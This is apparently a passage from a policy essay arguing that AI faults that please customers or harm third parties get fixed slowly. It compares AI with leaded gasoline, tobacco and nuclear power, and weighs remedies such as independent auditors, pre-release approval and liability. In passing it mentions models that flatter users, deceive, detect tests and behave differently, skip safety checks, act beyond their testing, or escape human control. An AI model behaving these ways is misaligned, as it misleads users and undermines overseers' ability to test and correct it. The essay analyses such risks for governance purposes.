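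Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the industry. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise, which was more aggressive than Waymo, failed. But regulators played a large part in Cruise's failure. California requires a permit for driverless taxis, and it suspended Cruise's about three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023. Regulators couldn't do the same to a chatbot, because chatbots don't need a permit like this.

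Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets are not always enough. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. They also concede that markets and regulators both did badly with social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a product. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. This is a large concession to the asymmetry thesis, because the uses that resemble social media are where we should expect profitable mistakes to last.

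Even if AI spreads slowly, that also gives less protection than it seems to, because a model can cause trouble before any customer adopts it. For example, one model applied for visas while Anthropic was still testing it.

In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argued for strengthening society's defences rather than restricting what AI companies release. Governments could, for example, help hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software, or screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures cost AI companies nothing, so they should pass easily if the asymmetry thesis is right. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the federal government has done little, which they blame on accumulated veto points and excessive procedure. This is evidence for inertia as a rival explanation, although Olson would add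 that hospitals, schools and small towns are too scattered to lobby hard for protection.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, takes the danger of an AI takeover more seriously, but he argued in 2023 that modest efforts might be enough to avoid one. AI systems of roughly human ability may be fairly easy to control with measures that companies would want anyway, such as paying people to attack their models or training some AI systems to find faults in others. Safe systems could then outnumber unsafe ones and do much of the research and monitoring. He noted that most successful human projects look messy from close up, and he expected the handling of AI to look messy too. He put the chance of avoiding a takeover without much better efforts at more than 10 percent. That estimate still allows for a high risk of takeover, and he wanted people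 to do more.

### Faults that sell products

These arguments all depend on someone noticing a fault and wanting to fix it. Customers complain when a model crashes, deletes their files or insults them. They are less likely to complain when it flatters them, keeps them talking for hours or finishes a job faster by skipping a safety check they didn't know about. These faults may even increase sales. An honest, attentive developer could therefore still repair mainly the faults that lose it money.

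Suppose, for illustration, that a product has 50 faults that annoy customers and 50 that please them, all equally harmful. Each year the developer repairs 80 percent of the remaining annoying faults and 10 percent of the remaining pleasing ones:

faults left after n years = 50 × 0.2ⁿ + 50 × 0.9ⁿ

After three years, about 37 faults are left, and nearly all of them please customers. The developer can truthfully say it has removed almost two-thirds of the faults, and users will find the product much better. But from then on, the harm shrinks by only about 10 percent a year.

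OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o was a little like this, since it withdrew the absurdly flattering update much sooner than the milder version.

Retraining a model until testers stop finding bad behaviour can also leave behind the bad behaviour they cannot detect. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Testers can examine a model's inner workings and get help from other AI systems. These methods may well be enough if somebody pays for a thorough search, but a developer has much less reason to look for deception that has not yet harmed anyone than to fix deception that cheats its customers.

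### Delay while use is growing

A slow repair does more damage if the use of the product is growing. Exposure could mean the number of people who use a faulty AI system or the number of tasks it carries out:

exposure at repair = exposure at start × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

If exposure doubles every nine months, for example, it will be eight times as high after a 27-month delay in repair (three doublings) and about a thousand times as high after a 90-month delay (ten doublings). The longer delay would also do about 146 times as much total harm as the shorter one, compared with 3.3 times if exposure stayed constant.

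Leaded gasoline spread much more slowly. Between the mid-1920s and the late 1950s, the amount of additive in an average gallon of American gasoline doubled about every five years. At that rate, the amount in each gallon would have less than tripled during a 90-month delay.

If exposure is measured by the number of people using a product, it cannot keep doubling for long, because a product with a billion users would reach roughly the whole world population after three more doublings. The number of tasks that AI systems perform could keep growing for longer. Much of that growth may also benefit the public, since a faulty system can still be worth having.

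AI might shorten the delay as well as making it more harmful. How much this helps depends on what takes up the time. Suppose people need 60 of the 90 months to notice the fault and trace its cause. If AI cuts this to six months, the total delay falls to 36 months and exposure grows sixteenfold instead of a thousandfold. But suppose people need only ten months to find the cause, and lobbying, votes and lawsuits take the other 80. Cutting the ten months to one then leaves a delay of 81 months, and exposure still grows about 500-fold.

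### Harm that nobody can undo

*Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance*, a general defence of innovation, holds that society usually finds a way to "adapt, and muddle through". That is true of most past technologies, but societies could recover from the damage those technologies did. Congress refunded the taxes that firms had overpaid because of the drafting errors of 2017. An AI company can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the company's own computers. It cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and no later repair will bring back somebody who has died. The worst case would be AI systems that humans could no longer switch off, because people would then be unable to correct any other mistakes.

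When a disaster is irreversible, the important figure is the chance that it happens before the mistake is fixed. Suppose the risk starts at 0.1 percent a year and doubles every nine months, in step with exposure. The chance of disaster is then less than 1 percent over a 27-month delay and about 67 percent over a 90-month delay. The starting figure is invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating such probabilities. They consider a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing the wrong goals so speculative that the true risk may be zero. If the starting risk were a hundred times smaller, the chance over 90 months would be about 1 percent. The calculation shows that a risk too small to worry about today could become serious before a slow correction is finished, but it doesn't establish whether slow correction would be disastrous.

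Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, set out two conditions for trial and error to work well. The effects of an error must be bearable, and clear news of it must arrive fairly promptly. Possible AI errors fall into all four of the resulting combinations:

| | People notice early | People notice late |
|---|---|---|
| Bearable damage | A chatbot flatters users absurdly | Chatbots slowly make heavy users lonelier |
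| Catastrophic damage | Attackers use a model to shut down power grids | A model that conceals its aims comes to run important systems |

OpenAI's method is well suited to the top left of the table. Its successes there are weak evidence that it would work in the bottom right, where a company could release many models without trouble and learn very little about the danger.

### How far AI resembles lead and tobacco

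AI companies have some reasons to fix their mistakes that Ethyl and the cigarette makers lacked. Leaded gasoline mostly harmed people who were not Ethyl's customers, whereas an AI system that leaks a bank's records harms an organised customer that can sue or switch to a rival. An accident can also harm a company more than the public. According to Morone and Woodhouse, the reactor accident at Three Mile Island gave people within fifty miles an average dose below 1 percent of a year's natural radiation, but it was a financial disaster for the plant's owner.

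Still, Kolt (2024) argues that AI developers are unlikely to bear the harm their systems do to society and are under heavy pressure to outpace their competitors. Ethyl had little competition for decades, so it could have waited for better evidence with little risk of losing customers to a rival. An AI company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause. Competition can also help catch mistakes, because companies like to point out each other's faults, but no company gains by exposing a fault they all share.

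Some of the industry's leaders are asking for binding rules, as Dario Amodei did in November, whereas Philip Morris supported regulation only decades after the evidence against cigarettes was clear. The public is also worried. In a 2025 Pew survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, while only a tenth were more excited than concerned. But public worry can fade before it leads to a rule. People were frightened of leaded gasoline in 1925, but a reassuring report allowed sales to resume within about a year.

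Detection could be much faster than it was for lead. Google already uses language models to help find security problems in widely used software, and similar systems could search medical records or accident reports for patterns that epidemiologists once took years to find. But these systems need data, and AI companies hold much of it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that some serious incidents may go unreported because the European duty to report them is limited. It gives two examples from 2026, one involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and the other a breach of an Australian government health portal.

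The comparison with lead seems too pessimistic for AI faults that hurt paying customers, and about right for faults that hurt everyone else. It may be too optimistic for the worst dangers, because lead did its damage gradually and they might not.

### Intelligent trial and error

In 1980, the British technology scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma now named after him. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that the dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. Officials have generally done better when they understood what caused a risk, even if the technology was new. AI is difficult by this measure because developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does.

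Collingridge advised keeping technologies flexible by preferring those that come in small units, take little time to build and don't tie up much capital. A nuclear power station meets none of these criteria. AI meets them only in part, since a company can change its software in a day, but data centres cost billions of dollars and investors expect a return on them.

Edward Woodhouse, who had worked for Lindblom at Yale, joined Collingridge in the 1990s to develop a method they called "intelligent trial and error". They kept Lindblom's assumption that people will make mistakes, but wanted people to prepare for them. Under their method, people start with precautions against the worst outcomes, actively look for harm, keep the technology easy to change, and expand its use only as they learn.

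The idea grew partly out of the study Woodhouse had written with Joseph Morone. They examined how the United States dealt with toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and global warming. They had expected to find that the country had handled these risks badly. Instead they found what they called a "surprisingly intelligent process", though an incomplete one.

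Genetic engineering came closest to their ideal. In the mid-1970s, scientists feared that bacteria with spliced genes might escape and cause epidemics. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, prohibited six classes of experiment and required the rest to use physical barriers and organisms unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Researchers then tested some of the worst possibilities. Because the results were reassuring, officials gradually dropped the prohibitions and most of the other restrictions. They were still learning by trial and error, but the precautions would probably have kept an error inside the laboratory.

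The way gene splicing was handled is an attractive precedent for AI, and some developers already test dangerous abilities in closed systems before release. But Morone and Woodhouse note that the risks of gene splicing were unusually easy to contain and test. Commercial pressure was also low because few companies depended on the technology yet. AI developers are much richer, and an AI model that can detect a test may behave differently outside it.

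From the mid-1960s, American nuclear regulators concentrated on preventing reactor cores from melting. Research into what a melting core would do largely stopped, because no core was supposed to melt. When one partly melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, engineers discovered that some of their basic assumptions were wrong. AI researchers could make a similar mistake if they study how to keep models under human control but not how to limit the damage if one escapes.

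Morone and Woodhouse's overall verdict is too generous. They wrote that the United States had suffered no catastrophe from these technologies, and they defined a severe threat as one that could kill thousands of people a year. But asbestos was already killing that many when they wrote. They also deliberately left out the politics of interest groups, so their study can't show whether intelligent trial and error still works when a profitable industry opposes it.

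Morone and Woodhouse were too gloomy about ozone. Acting on a theory, the United States had banned most aerosol sprays that used ozone-destroying chemicals, but few countries followed, and Morone and Woodhouse thought international action "improbable". In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had endorsed international limits the year before. It expected to sell substitutes, so its interests had changed, as General Motors' had over lead.

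### Evidence and outside evaluators

Most measures that would speed up the repair of profitable mistakes would cost AI companies money or limit their freedom, so if the asymmetry thesis is right, these measures will also be slow to pass. Timing may therefore matter as much as design. Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, argues that American agencies tend to miss their best opportunity to regulate a new technology. They must justify a new rule in detail, so they wait for better evidence. Meanwhile the industry grows and people get used to its products, and by the time the agency is ready to act, the industry can stop it. Wansley admits he can't prove this in general and relies on cases such as fracking and e-cigarettes. AI companies already fund election campaigns, so part of the opportunity to regulate them may have passed.

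Public research funding helps scientists measure harm and find its cause sooner. The leaded gasoline committee asked for such funding in 1926 and did not get it. It is also probably the easiest remedy to pass, because sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor support it, along with duties to report incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers. The main drawback is wasted effort. Morone and Woodhouse complain that a 1983 scientific report on global warming made over a hundred research recommendations without identifying the questions whose answers would determine whether to act.

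Outside evaluators can find faults that a company does not want to look for, provided they can examine its unreleased models and internal records. The auditors that six companies promised the White House this month may do some of this, but it matters who chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

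AI evaluators would need similar independence. Giving them access to an unreleased model adds people who could leak or steal it. Evaluators may also know less about the model than its developers, and a clean report from a weak evaluator could delay a repair by making officials complacent.

### Approval before release

Requiring approval before release does more than any other remedy to change who benefits from doubt about a new model's safety. The model stays off the market by default, so the company loses money for as long as the doubt lasts.

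Reviewing models before release is also the most expensive option, as the history of drug approval shows. Suppose a review delays ten AI models by three months each, and each model is worth $4 billion a year to the public. If nine of the models are safe, delaying them costs $9 billion, so the review is worthwhile only if it prevents more than $9 billion of harm from the tenth. It could easily do so if the tenth model's fault might kill many people, but not if the fault is that the model uses irritating phrases.

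Approval needs a standard of safety as well, and experience cannot confirm that a product meets a very strict one. A rule of thumb in statistics is that

trouble-free years needed ≈ 3 ÷ acceptable yearly risk

American nuclear regulators proposed a safety goal in 1982. In one case Morone and Woodhouse work through, it allowed a reactor one fatal accident in 10,000 years. To confirm that from experience, 100 reactors would have to run for 300 years without such an accident. Regulators had to rely on calculations instead, which critics could always dispute. Officials who can't be sure may keep asking for one more precaution. Morone and Woodhouse cite an estimate that one reactor safety device cost $3 billion for every life it saved, about 21,000 times the $140,000 per life for highway safety programmes.

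Narayanan and Kapoor object that rules written in advance can misjudge which uses are risky, and that limits on who may build powerful models would concentrate control in a few companies. A failure in one widely used model could then affect everybody. Lindblom similarly warned that a central authority may also protect the powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to control particular uses, which seems right for most uses, but it doesn't help much with a model that is dangerous before anybody has bought it.

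As a compromise, Wansley proposes letting agencies temporarily ban a risky technology while they organise experiments with it, and requiring them to write a rule or lift the ban when the experiments end. The time limit would make a wrongful delay less damaging. But Wansley accepts that experiments may be impossible or unethical when the danger is catastrophic, and that a temporary ban makes little sense when harm takes decades to appear. For AI, the idea works best for dangers that researchers can reproduce safely on a closed network.

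### Deadlines, liability and compensation

A legal deadline speeds up an agency's decision. The EPA issued its 1973 lead rule only after a court gave it thirty days to act. But courts can't supply missing evidence, and an agency in a hurry may write a rule that another court strikes down. Deadlines also favour those who can afford to sue, often companies.

In 1984, Congress told the EPA to set standards for treating hazardous waste. If the agency missed the final deadline in May 1990, companies would lose the right to put the untreated waste in landfills. This gave them a strong interest in getting the standards finished, and the EPA completed the last of them at about the deadline. A similar law for AI could ban sales of a certain kind of system after a fixed date unless regulators had approved a safety standard by then. Such a law would do serious harm if officials were late for reasons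 unrelated to the companies, because useful products would disappear from the market.

Liability makes a profitable mistake less profitable, so it could affect every step of a correction. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for faults before anyone complains. But victims must show what caused their injuries, which is hard when the harm is diffuse, and fear of lawsuits may keep useful products off the market. Liability can also discourage a company from studying its own products, since a jury may see the results. A company with $50 billion in assets that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for only a twentieth of it. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized accidents, but no insurer could cover the largest ones.

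The remaining option is to pay companies to stop resisting. Lindblom suggested this at the end of *Politics and Markets*, pointing out that arms manufacturers accept close government control in return for assured profits. He thought other industries might accept a similar bargain. McNaugher (1980), in *Business and Bureaucracy*, agreed this was possible but expected it to be expensive. Many arms manufacturers submit to control because they have no other customer. Companies with plenty of customers would demand much more, especially since Lindblom thought executives value their freedom to run the business. The government would also need a large bureaucracy to check companies' costs and decisions, and McNaugher doubted that elected officials could control it.

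These objections are strong against paying an entire industry to comply, and AI companies would be particularly expensive to pay. Paying companies to repair harmful products could also encourage them to make more such products. Narrower payments have a better record. In 1997 Congress offered drug companies six extra months without generic competition if they tested certain medicines in children, which they had seldom done because the market was small. Patients paid higher prices during those months, and in return doctors got hundreds of studies showing which drugs worked in children and at what dose.
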